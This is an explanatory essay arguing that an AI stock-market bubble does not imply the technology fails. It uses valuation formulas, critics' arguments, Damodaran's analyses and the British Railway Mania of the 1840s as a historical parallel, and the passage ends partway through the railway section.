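# Does an AI bubble mean that AI does not work?

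## What is a bubble, and how do people get from it to a technology that fails?

People who warn of an "AI bubble" think investors may have paid more for artificial intelligence companies than those companies will ever earn for them. The worry grew as share prices rose. Between OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and late October 2025, seven large American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) added about $15.3 trillion in market value. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the Delft economist Servaas Storm (2025) compared that figure with the industry's plans to spend some $5 trillion on data centres by 2030. By then, analysts at the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks were warning that valuations had climbed to levels last seen around the internet crash of 2000. Thornhill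 (2025) wrote of these warnings in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, "The implicit message is that AI is overhyped."

Whether that message follows depends on what a bubble is, and on what people mean when they say that a technology works.

### Fundamental value and price

The fundamental value of an asset is the present value of all the cash it will pay its owners. Investors mark down money that arrives later or is risky, and the yearly rate at which they do so is the discount rate. For an asset that will pay C₁ dollars after one year, C₂ after two and so on, with a discount rate r, the fundamental value V is

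V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A bubble is a rise in an asset's price well above what its future income is worth today, and a fall usually follows. At a discount rate of 10%, a machine that will pay its owner $110 in a year and nothing after that is worth $100 today. If eager buyers bid it up to $300, its price is in a bubble.

The formula is hard to apply to real companies because every payment in it lies in the future. Goldfarb and Kirsch open *Bubbles and Crashes*, their history of speculation in new technologies, with eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000 its share price of $86 implied a value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than that of the chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. By November the shares had fallen to $6.25, and in March 2001 eToys shut down. Even in this seemingly clear case of a bubble, an investor who believed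 the chief executive's claim that revenue was growing by 40% a month, and expected that growth to last, could correctly calculate a value of $7.7 billion. Goldfarb and Kirsch concede that an ingenious person can justify any price.

A crash does not prove that investors overpaid. Someone who pays $50 for an even chance of winning $100 has paid a fair price, even if they win nothing. For this reason, Goldfarb and Kirsch use the neutral term "boom and bust" for a large rise and fall in prices, whether or not the rise was justified. When they call an episode a bubble, they rely on signs that a historian can observe, namely that many novices invested and a recognisable story about the technology was circulating.

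### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, uses this difficulty to object to the concept of a bubble itself. He and Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen, had been arguing about bubbles for years, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2013). Fama's prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, if steep rises carried prices too high, somebody should be able to forecast the decline from what investors knew at the time. Fama holds that every statistical attempt to do so has failed, and that people identify bubbles in hindsight.

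In a 2016 discussion with his colleague Eugene Fama for Chicago Booth Review, Richard Thaler defined a bubble in the usual way, as prices above a rational valuation. Fama replied, "That's great, but what's the test of that?" Thaler admitted that the clean tests come from unusual cases, such as a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA that owned nothing in Cuba. On the day President Obama announced warmer relations with the island, the fund's price went from 10 to 15% below the value of its holdings to 70% above it. Anyone could see that the fund was mispriced because its holdings had market prices, whereas an AI company's future profits have no market price to check its valuation against.

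The internet boom was a harder case. Fama, Welch and colleagues argued about it in 2002, in *An Email Exchange on Efficient Markets*, and neither Fama nor Welch persuaded the other. Fama calculated that the technology and internet companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 had a combined value of about $840 billion, roughly that of two Microsofts, and asked whether it had been unreasonable to expect two Microsofts to come out of so many firms. Ivo Welch, a former student of his, answered that prices rose far above that level after the companies went public. He also asked why the story behind those prices had seemed so sensible in March 2000 and so foolish by September, although little new information had arrived in between.

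A later study, *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019), examined American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found that Fama is right that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices does not, on average, predict unusually low returns. But a crash is much more likely after such a rise, and features such as volatility and the issue of new shares help to forecast one. Of the paper's 40 sharp run-ups since 1928, 21 ended in a crash and 19 did not, according to The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. So while the boom lasts, "AI is in a bubble" is a judgement of probability, and any argument that starts from it is uncertain too.

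Shiller prefers a definition that doesn't use V. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, he describes a bubble as a situation in which news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person and amplifies stories that might justify the rise. This fits much of what happens in a boom. It also leaves open whether the stories are true, since a true story can spread this way as easily as a false one.

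### Four meanings of "it works"

People who say that AI works, or that it does not, may have any of four things in mind:

1. **Task.** The technology can do the job. This is capability, which tests and results measure, and sales and share prices do not.
2. **Benefit.** Its users are better off for having it.
3. **Revenue.** Its users pay enough to cover what it costs to provide.
4. **Return.** Its makers' shareholders get back more than they put in, with allowance for delay and risk.

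An AI product can work without being useful, be useful without making money, and make money without being a good investment. A program may draft a sound contract but save a lawyer no time if she has to check every line. A student may learn a great deal from a free chatbot and never pay for it. A company may comfortably cover its costs and still be a bad investment for someone who paid three times what its profits justify.

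A bubble concerns only the shareholders' return, because it is a gap between V and the price, and the price is not part of the other three. The machine from the earlier example runs as well at $300 as at $100, and its users get the same benefit and pay the same amount to use it. But someone who buys the machine for $300 earns a lower return than someone who buys it for $100.

However, if a technology cannot do its task, any high price for it is too high, because it will sooner or later earn its owners nothing. Much of the confusion about AI comes from wrongly inferring the reverse, that an overpriced technology must not work.

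It is easy to slide between these meanings without noticing. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), Jeremy Hsu reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the technology industry will fall $800 billion short of the annual revenue it needs to pay for its data centres. He finds the shortfall unsurprising because most businesses see little return from AI tools, and he cites MIT researchers who found that 95% of companies got nothing from their pilot projects. Hsu may well be right that the industry's revenue shortfall is linked to how little businesses benefit from AI, but neither figure measures what the models can do. A pilot can disappoint because the project was badly planned, even if the model is capable.

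### The inference in two forms

The weak form of the inference reaches a conclusion about the present:

1. Shares in AI companies trade well above fundamental value.
2. They do so because investors think AI can do more today than it really can.
3. Therefore AI's makers oversell its present abilities.

The strong form reaches a conclusion about the future:

1. Shares in AI companies trade well above fundamental value.
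2. Only a halt in AI progress could leave the companies' future cash so far below what the price requires.
3. Therefore AI progress will stop.

In both forms people usually leave the second premise unspoken, and it does nearly all the work.

The weak form is too narrow because investors can be right about what a model does and wrong about how many customers will pay, what rivals will charge, or how much of the benefit the makers will keep as profit. They may also buy simply because they expect to sell to someone else. Storm gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue or product that raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Investors could not have overrated a product that didn't exist, so if the valuation was absurd, it was for another reason.

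The hidden premise of the strong form is wrong because progress can itself destroy profits. Two of Storm's own financial arguments depend on this. He expects the chips in data centres to become obsolete within two or three years because better ones keep arriving. He also expects Chinese companies to undercut American ones with models of similar quality. He calculates that a news site would pay $70 a month to summarise its articles with one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and $3,750 with an OpenAI model. If progress stopped, the first problem would ease because old chips would hold their value for longer.

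A loss of research funding after a crash would not be a reason to think that the technology has reached a natural limit. Someone might also defend the strong form by arguing that a crash would cut off this funding, but that is a claim about what a bubble causes, and it needs evidence about how research is funded.

### What the critics actually argue

The best-known pessimistic arguments rest on more than the claim that there is a bubble. Storm and Hubert Horan, a long-standing critic of Uber's finances, both combine claims about money with separate claims about the limits of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

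In an earlier paper, *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, published in September 2025, Storm argued that language models had reached "peak GenAI", that more chips and data centres would not produce artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can), and that a bubble was about to burst for that reason. He pointed out that GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched in August, could not label Oregon on a map. He cited Apple research in which models failed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, even when given the solution procedure. He also cited a finding from MIT and Harvard that a model could predict a planet's next position without recovering Newton's law of gravity. He concluded that current language models could neither reason nor create new explanatory knowledge, but he exempted specialised tools, such as those that predict the structure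 of proteins. The form of his argument is sound, because if the models had stalled and investors had paid for general intelligence, they had overpaid.

His December paper combines arguments about finance, construction and capability. He predicts that revenue will never repay the data centres while the cost of running models climbs, and that companies will borrow enormous sums against chips that soon lose their value. Those are financial arguments, as is his worry about circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. He also describes physical limits on construction, since a buyer who ordered a gas turbine from Mitsubishi in late 2025 would wait until 2030 for it. His claim that scaling, the building of ever larger models, is "hitting a wall" is about capability. His revenue forecast also depends partly on capability, because one reason he expects customers to pay little is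 that he thinks the services are modest.

Storm followed the same pattern in *Russell's Teapot*, which he wrote for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in April 2026 to summarize another working paper on the AI boom. He calls scaling a dead end and errors a structural property of language models. Separately, he argues that flat subscription fees do not cover the cost of heavy users, and that war in the Gulf is pushing up energy prices and keeping interest rates high. Higher interest rates would lower the value of AI shares regardless of what the models could do.

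In *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, spring 2026), Horan reports that OpenAI spent $2.25 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, that its own forecasts implied losses of $113 billion through 2028, and that only 3% of the people who use ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot pay anything. He also holds that language models match statistical patterns and "cannot think". He connects the finances to the technology by arguing that the investment can pay off only if superintelligence arrives by about 2028. He grants that language models have some value, and asks whether it is enough to justify trillions of dollars.

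His parallel is Uber, which lost $33 billion between 2010 and 2022. Uber carried passengers throughout those years, and Horan's complaint is that in 2016 they paid only 56% of what the service cost. The parallel supports his case about revenue but not his case about thinking, because nobody disputed that Uber's service worked.

### How the capability claims have held up

The technical half of these arguments was doubtful when Storm first made it, and later evidence has weakened it further. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. Two months earlier Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that pairs language models with a program that tests their proposals. It found a way to multiply two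 four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason or produce new knowledge.

AI's abilities had not peaked in 2025 either. Storm and Horan both cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR also estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the best public model, that length rose from about one hour in March 2025 to more than two hours that August, and models have kept improving through 2026.

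The complaint that models make things up is still partly justified. In his summary for INET, Storm put the error rates of leading models at roughly 3 to 8% on general factual questions, and as high as 30 to 50% on complex reasoning. His view that the fault is beyond repair is less certain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that models keep making things up partly because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and developers can change the tests.

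These results remove the reason Storm gave in September 2025 for expecting a crash. They barely affect his arguments about debt and revenue, or Horan's about losses, because a model that proves theorems may still cost more to run than its users will pay.

### People who believe in both the bubble and the technology

Some of the people with the most at stake in AI say openly that investors have gone too far. Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, reports that at a dinner with journalists in August 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI" and whether AI was "the most important thing to happen in a very long time", and answered yes to both.

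Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, took the same position in Turin on 3 October 2025. "This is a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles," he said, as quoted in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025). He compared it to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which produced life-saving drugs and large losses for shareholders, and he rejected the inference from a bubble to a technology that fails: "That doesn’t mean anything that is happening isn’t real. AI is real".

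Altman and Bezos both gain if the public keeps its faith in AI through a fall in share prices. At the same dinner, Altman told the journalists to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, money it would have to raise, and the valuations he called "insane" were those of tiny start-ups that compete with OpenAI for capital. Bezos is Amazon's executive chair, as Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble* notes, and Amazon was increasing its spending on AI. He has also put his own money into generative AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI in an ‘industrial bubble’ but will benefit society, says Bezos* (2025). Their word that AI is real is therefore weak evidence, though the position they describe is consistent.

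People with less to sell have also taken this position. Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, expected AI to change the world but complained that "some people are confusing that with the investments being successful". The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram told an audience in London that AI was "obviously" in a bubble and that talk of artificial general intelligence was meaningless. In the same interview, he argued that AI could transform scientific discovery.

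Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the same mistake in reverse. When Thornhill raised the danger of over-investment, Schmidt replied that the investors "are not stupid" and would not take the risk if they did not believe in enormous long-run returns. But the people who paid $86 a share for eToys also believed in large returns.

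## How can a technology work while its investors lose money?

The investors whom Schmidt defended could be right about AI and still lose their money. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profit, and what that profit is worth today depends only partly on the quality of the technology. A model first has to create value for somebody, for instance by saving a law firm a thousand hours of reading. Its makers keep part of that value as profit, and their customers keep the rest. The profit may go to companies the investor does not own shares in, and it may take years to arrive. Investors discount future profit at a rate that depends on interest rates and on how risky they think the companies are.

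### A worked example

Adding up discounted payments one by one is tedious for a company that may last for decades, so analysts often assume that profit grows at a constant yearly rate g. If next year's profit is P and the owners receive all of it in cash, the fundamental value is

V = P/(1 + r) + P(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + P(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as the discount rate r is higher than g, the terms shrink, and the endless sum comes to

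V = P/(r − g)

Economists call such a stream of payments a growing perpetuity. Its value equals profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate.

Suppose that AI creates $2 trillion of value a year and that AI companies keep 10%, or $200 billion, as profit. If that profit grows by 3% a year and the discount rate is 8%, the companies are together worth $200 billion / (0.08 − 0.03) = $4 trillion. The table varies the other assumptions but keeps the value AI creates at $2 trillion a year.

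| What changes | First year's profit | Calculation (trillions of dollars) | Value of the AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 billion | 0.2/(0.08 − 0.03) | $4 trillion |
| Makers keep 5% instead of 10% | $100 billion | 0.1/(0.08 − 0.03) | $2 trillion |
| The discount rate rises to 9% | $200 billion | 0.2/(0.09 − 0.03) | $3.33 trillion |
| Profits start five years later | $200 billion | 4/1.08⁵ | $2.72 trillion |
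| All three | $100 billion | 0.1/(0.09 − 0.03)/1.09⁵ | $1.08 trillion |

With the delay in the table, the makers' profit still starts at $200 billion, but five years late. (If the starting profit grew during the delay, the companies would be worth $3.16 trillion.) With all three changes, someone who bought every AI company for $4 trillion would lose 73% of that money, even though the models did exactly what the buyer expected. AI's users would gain the $100 billion a year that the makers failed to keep.

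AI could even improve while its makers lost value. If better models doubled the value created to $4 trillion a year, but competition among equally good rivals cut the makers' share from 10% to 3%, their annual profit would fall from $200 billion to $120 billion. At 20 times profit, the companies would be worth $2.4 trillion.

The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Assuming growth of 3.5% instead of 3% raises the $4 trillion to $4.44 trillion, and nobody can forecast an industry's long-run growth to within half a percentage point. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the Oxford finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) mocks analysts who try. Some value Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at $1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion, and he suspects the gap depends on whether they assumed perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. He is right that such formulas cannot settle what an AI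 company is worth, but they can show how much its price depends on assumptions that have nothing to do with what its models can do.

### How much innovators keep

The 10% in the example is a guess, and the best-known estimate for innovation in general is far lower. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, estimated the extra profit companies earn by innovating, using figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

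His method relies on what happens to prices when production becomes cheaper. If a company finds a way to make its product with less labour and equipment, and no rival can copy it, the company can leave its price alone and keep the whole saving. If rivals copy it at once, competition pushes the price down by as much as the cost, and customers get everything. Nordhaus could therefore infer the innovators' share by comparing the growth of productivity with what happened to profits. He put that share at about 7% when an innovation is new and at about 2.2% of the total benefit over time, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*

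The second figure is lower because rivals catch up. Nordhaus judged that the innovator's extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year, while the benefit to the public lasts. The perpetuity formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. At a discount rate of 9%, a lasting benefit of $1 a year is worth 1/0.09, or $11.11. For a profit that starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20% a year, the 20% is added to the discount rate, so the profit is worth 0.07/(0.09 + 0.20), or 24 cents. That is 2.2% of $11.11. If AI's makers kept 2.2% of the value in the worked example, their companies would be worth $0.88 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

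Nordhaus also asked what investors in the internet boom must have believed. He imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of output and whose productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. This would at first add about $75 billion a year to the public's benefit. If the entrepreneurs kept 90% of the gains, the value of their companies would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. So a real and very large technical advance could justify the prices, but only if its makers kept nearly all the benefit. If they kept only 2.2% of the gains, the same advance would justify a rise of about $150 billion.

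A paper on this subject, which the blogger Antoine Buteau has summarised, has the phrase "alchemist fallacy" in its title. An alchemist who could turn lead into gold would grow rich only until others learned how and gold became cheap.

The 2.2% is an average across a whole economy over half a century, so it is a poor forecast for any one industry. It also counts gains that no company could have charged for, such as those from better management or public research. Drug companies keep more of the value they create while their patents last, and AI companies might too if only a few can afford to train the best models. Still, anyone who expects AI companies to keep a third or a half of that value needs to explain why they would do so much better than innovators usually have.

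The finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, examined the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before its planned stock market listing. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. The cost of compute (the computing power that trains and runs the models) had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. After an adjusted operating loss of over $8 billion in the first half of the year, the company reported an operating profit for the latest quarter. But revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Damodaran attributes this to a shortage of compute, to OpenAI's growing market share, and to businesses that switched to cheaper open models, which anyone may download and run. A business that gets good enough work from a cheaper model still finds AI useful, but Anthropic loses revenue it would otherwise have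 earned.

### Which companies get the profit

Investors can be right about the AI makers' total profit and still own the wrong companies. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Damodaran divides the industry into suppliers of chips and equipment, such as Nvidia; builders of data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon; product companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent the data centres and sell AI services; and customers. Customers ultimately have to pay for everything else. He estimates that AI products and services bring in about $250 billion a year. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI capital spending in 2026.

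Accounting rules hide part of this gap for a while. When a builder buys chips, the supplier counts the whole payment as revenue that year, but the builder spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. The two companies' combined reported profits therefore rise as soon as building starts, even if the builder has no paying customers yet. If those customers never come, the loss falls on the builder, which has already paid the supplier and is left with an unused data centre.

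Wang and Chen conclude that bubbles are more likely in some parts of the industry than in others. The leading chip companies already earn large profits, while many start-ups that sell applications earn little and could lose their customers to similar products. An investor who bought only the start-ups could lose everything in a year when AI's total profits rose. Nearly all of a technology's pioneers can also disappoint their shareholders. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, recalls that enthusiasts in the 1840s were right that railways would transform Britain, but railway shares still lost most of their value.

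### Time and interest rates

The discount rate can change in a month for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 2026 the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds, which investors use as a starting point for discount rates, rose from 4.75% to 5.29%. *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (Damodaran, 2026) places that rise in the top tenth of 770 monthly changes since 1962. If the discount rate in the worked example rose by as much, from 8% to 8.54%, the AI companies would be worth $3.61 trillion, about 10% less than before. Share prices held up that month, and Damodaran attributes the market's resilience in 2026 to higher profits than investors had expected. A change in one term can therefore hide a change in another, and investors cannot tell from the share price alone which has changed.

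When a market matures slowly, the revenue a company needs to justify its valuation rises more than people tend to expect. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026), Damodaran calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to be worth $2 trillion, the figure then rumoured for its listing. He assumed that it would keep 30% of its revenue as profit after tax and that investors would require a return of 10% a year. If the AI market took ten years to mature, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of almost $1.2 trillion by then, and if it took fifteen years, almost $2 trillion. The required revenue rises because an investment that must earn 10% a year has to grow by a further 61% over the five extra years.

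### The big market delusion

Even investors who judge the size of a market correctly can overpay for the companies in it. Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will have a single winner, whose future profits are worth $100 billion today. If the ten have equal chances, each is worth $10 billion. But if the investors in each company believe it has a 30% chance of winning, they will pay $30 billion for it, and the ten will cost $300 billion. The investors' estimates of their chances add up to 300%, so they cannot all be right, even though nobody has overestimated the technology or the market.

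*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) argues that investors repeatedly pay too much for companies in large new markets. These markets attract unusually confident founders, and venture capitalists who are just as confident that they can pick the winners. Investors then compare young companies by their users or revenue, without working out what profits would justify the price. As a result, nobody has to explain how all the companies could succeed at once, and the group becomes too expensive, although a few companies may be worth their price.

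*The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) describes a test of whether investors were paying too much for online advertising companies in August 2015. For each listed company, Damodaran fixed the profit margin, the discount rate and the investment needed for growth, then raised revenue growth until the company's calculated value matched its market price. Facebook, for example, would need revenue of $129 billion in 2025. The listed companies together would need $523 billion, and that total left out private companies such as Snapchat. Damodaran expected the whole online advertising market to reach only $466 billion by 2025, even if half of all advertising moved online. He concluded that investors were paying too much for the group.

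Facebook's parent Meta and Google's parent Alphabet reported selling about $425 billion of advertising between them in 2024, nearly as much as Damodaran had allowed for the entire market in 2025. Facebook's shareholders of 2015 did very well. Some smaller companies fared as he expected. By 2019 several had failed or sold themselves to rivals, and shares in Twitter and Snap had done poorly. His test can show that prices are inconsistent with a forecast of the market, but the forecast itself may be wrong.

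Cannabis is a better case for the theory. In October 2018, as Canada legalised the drug, the ten largest listed growers and sellers were together worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Tilray, the most valuable, had a market value of more than $13 billion and revenue of $28 million. A year later cannabis shares had lost more than half their total value, and Tilray's had fallen by 81%. The drug still worked, but Damodaran argues that investors had given too little thought to competition, including from illegal sellers, who were cheaper.

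Damodaran applied the same reasoning to AI in August 2026. He put the combined price of all companies that sell AI products at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and assumed that they would keep 20% of their revenue as profit. To justify that price, they would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue if the market matured in ten years, and more than $8 trillion if it took fifteen. Revenue would have to grow by 35% a year to rise from $250 billion to $5 trillion in ten years. AI companies have lately grown faster than that, so the target is not absurd, but few industries have grown that fast for a decade.

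He had no forecast of the AI market that he trusted enough to compare with the $5 trillion. He dismissed a $22 trillion forecast that bankers had made for Elon Musk's company xAI as "more hallucination than estimate". His test therefore shows how much revenue the prices require, but not that they are too high. Two months later he valued Anthropic alone at $1.48 trillion, assuming that its revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), reports that his estimates of that year's revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. In November, according to Phalippou, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. A co-author of the big market delusion thus thought that one of the most expensive AI companies might be worth its price. This is consistent with the theory, which is about the combined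 price of all the rivals.

### "The technology works, so there is no bubble"

Many people in the industry make the opposite mistake. When Fortune (2025) sorted executives' opinions about an AI bubble into three camps, one of them held that there was no bubble because demand for AI far exceeded supply. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is among the technology leaders who argue from real demand in the Gulf News article by Dayanand, *Industry leaders push back on ‘AI bubble’ talk*. His colleague Kevin Deierling rejects the comparison with the internet crash in MoneySense's *Is the AI boom a ‘bubble’?*, which also points to rising adoption and a technology that is ready for companies to use. The argument runs:

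1. AI works, and people want it.
2. If a technology works and people want it, its makers will earn enough to justify their share prices.
3. Therefore there is no AI bubble.

This argument has a second premise that people usually leave unstated, just as the argument that a bubble means the technology fails does, and the premise is false for the same reasons.

Strong demand does not guarantee a profit, because demand depends on what the seller charges. Uber had plenty of passengers in the years when their fares did not cover the cost of their rides. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) points out that an online calculator from the Financial Times ignores costs. It estimates Anthropic's worth by multiplying the company's expected revenue by a number that the reader chooses. In Baker's example, revenue and costs are both $300 billion. With a multiple of five,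 the calculator would value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, although the company would make no profit.

A supplier's sales are also weak evidence about its customers' profits. Tsipursky (2026), in *AI investment boom makes the ‘AI bubble’ argument look tired*, points to Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data centre business would bring in about $300 billion a year, more than Damodaran's estimate for all AI products and services. Some gap is normal early on, because chips remain in use for several years. But the fact that builders are buying chips does not prove that their own customers will eventually pay enough to cover the cost. Tsipursky concedes that Nvidia's results do not show that every AI share is sensibly priced.

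Present demand is an even weaker guide to profits more than ten years away, which account for 62% of the $4 trillion in the worked example. Dayanand's article describes AI data centres as running at full capacity, but that is little help in predicting what rivals will charge in the late 2030s. A rise in interest rates would also lower the value of those distant profits, even if demand stayed strong.

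The first premise does support a weaker conclusion. If AI works and people will pay for it, AI companies are probably worth something, and fast-growing sales are a reason to value them more highly. Wang and Chen rightly warn that shares can look expensive by the usual measures because investors expect growth that will come. But investors may already have paid for that growth. Dubach (2026) makes this point in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* by comparing two market reports. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stressed AI's revenue and the heavy use of AI chips, while the investment manager AQR calculated that expensive American shares would earn modest returns. Both could be correct, and Dubach notes that each had a commercial interest in its view.

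To show that there is no bubble, someone has to estimate what the companies' future profits are worth and compare that with what investors pay for the companies, as Damodaran did for Anthropic. His forecast of nearly $1 trillion in revenue in 2036 may prove far too high, but people will be able to check it against the company's accounts for that year.

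## What happened to the railways after the mania of the 1840s?

During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, British investors also paid for revenue they expected years later. They bid up railway shares between 1843 and 1845 and spent the next five years paying for the track, and the shares lost more than half their peak value. By 1850, investors could compare their expectations with the railways' accounts. Economic historians have since reconstructed prices, dividends, mileage and revenue for these years, so we can examine the shares and the technology separately.

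### The boom

Railways were already an established technology when the boom began. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, had opened in 1830. After a smaller boom in the mid-1830s, companies had about 2,000 miles of line in service by 1843, and trains linked almost all the major cities of England. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) quotes the Economist as saying in September 1843 that most of the great English lines already existed. Share prices had fallen in 1837, but the lines begun in the 1830s later paid average dividends of 5 to 6%, and a few paid 10%. With good harvests and low interest rates, investors wanted more lines.

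A company needed Parliament's permission to build a railway, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit their plans by 30 November, and parliamentary committees heard evidence for and against each line in the following session.

Investors paid for their shares in stages. They paid a deposit and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, which the company demanded as building went on. Suppose a £20 share required a £2 deposit. If investors came to expect the fully paid share to be worth 10% more, or £22, the part-paid share would be worth about £4, twice the deposit. If they expected it to be worth 10% less, or £18, the part-paid share would be worthless and its owner would still owe £18.

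*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) builds a weekly share price index of the established railways from tables in the Railway Times. The index rose 72% between January 1843 and its peak on 8 August 1845, while shares in other large companies rose 16%. That autumn promoters rushed to submit new schemes before the November deadline. The Times listed 1,263 new projects with a combined cost of £563 million, more than Britain produced in a year, and promoters submitted about 800 schemes in time.

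### The calls and the fall

By then prices had started to fall. Potato blight appeared in September 1845, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, and Campbell's index fell by 18% from its peak by the end of November. But investors had paid for only a small part of the construction they had committed to fund. Odlyzko's figures show that Parliament approved the largest batch of lines in 1846 and that spending peaked a year later. The last column gives spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year.

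| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

Railway spending in 1847 equalled three quarters of the national government's tax revenue, and Odlyzko estimates that the workforce building the lines was about twice the size of the British Army. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

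Railway shares steadied in 1846 but fell from January 1847, through a banking crisis that autumn and a revolution in France the following year. At the end of 1850, Campbell's index stood at 734, 57% below its peak. An investor who had bought at the peak and reinvested every dividend had lost 44%. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway had cost £50 when first issued, had once reached £120, and were now worth £20.

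Companies abandoned or postponed many of their plans, but by the end of 1850 they had opened about half of the roughly 8,000 miles that Parliament had authorised between 1844 and 1846. Odlyzko explains that shareholders kept paying, without enthusiasm, because so much money had already gone into construction that a small return on a finished line was better than nothing from an unfinished one.

### The railways after the crash

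The growth of railway traffic did not stop when the shares collapsed. Odlyzko's tables, which draw on modern reconstructions of the accounts, run to 1860:

| Year | Miles open | Passenger revenue (£ million) | Goods revenue (£ million) | Total revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
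| 1848 | 5,345 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Total railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, while share prices collapsed, and doubled again by 1860. It rose every year until 1858, when it fell by less than 1% before recovering. Customers spent 1.1% of GDP on railways in 1845, 2.4% in 1850 and 3.5% in 1860.

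Travel grew faster than passenger revenue because fares were falling. The average passenger paid about 1.8 old pence a mile in 1845 and 1.5 in 1848 (there were 240 old pence in a pound). Passenger revenue rose by 44% in those three years, so the distance people travelled must have risen by about 70%. Goods traffic grew faster still, and from 1852 it brought in more revenue than passengers did.

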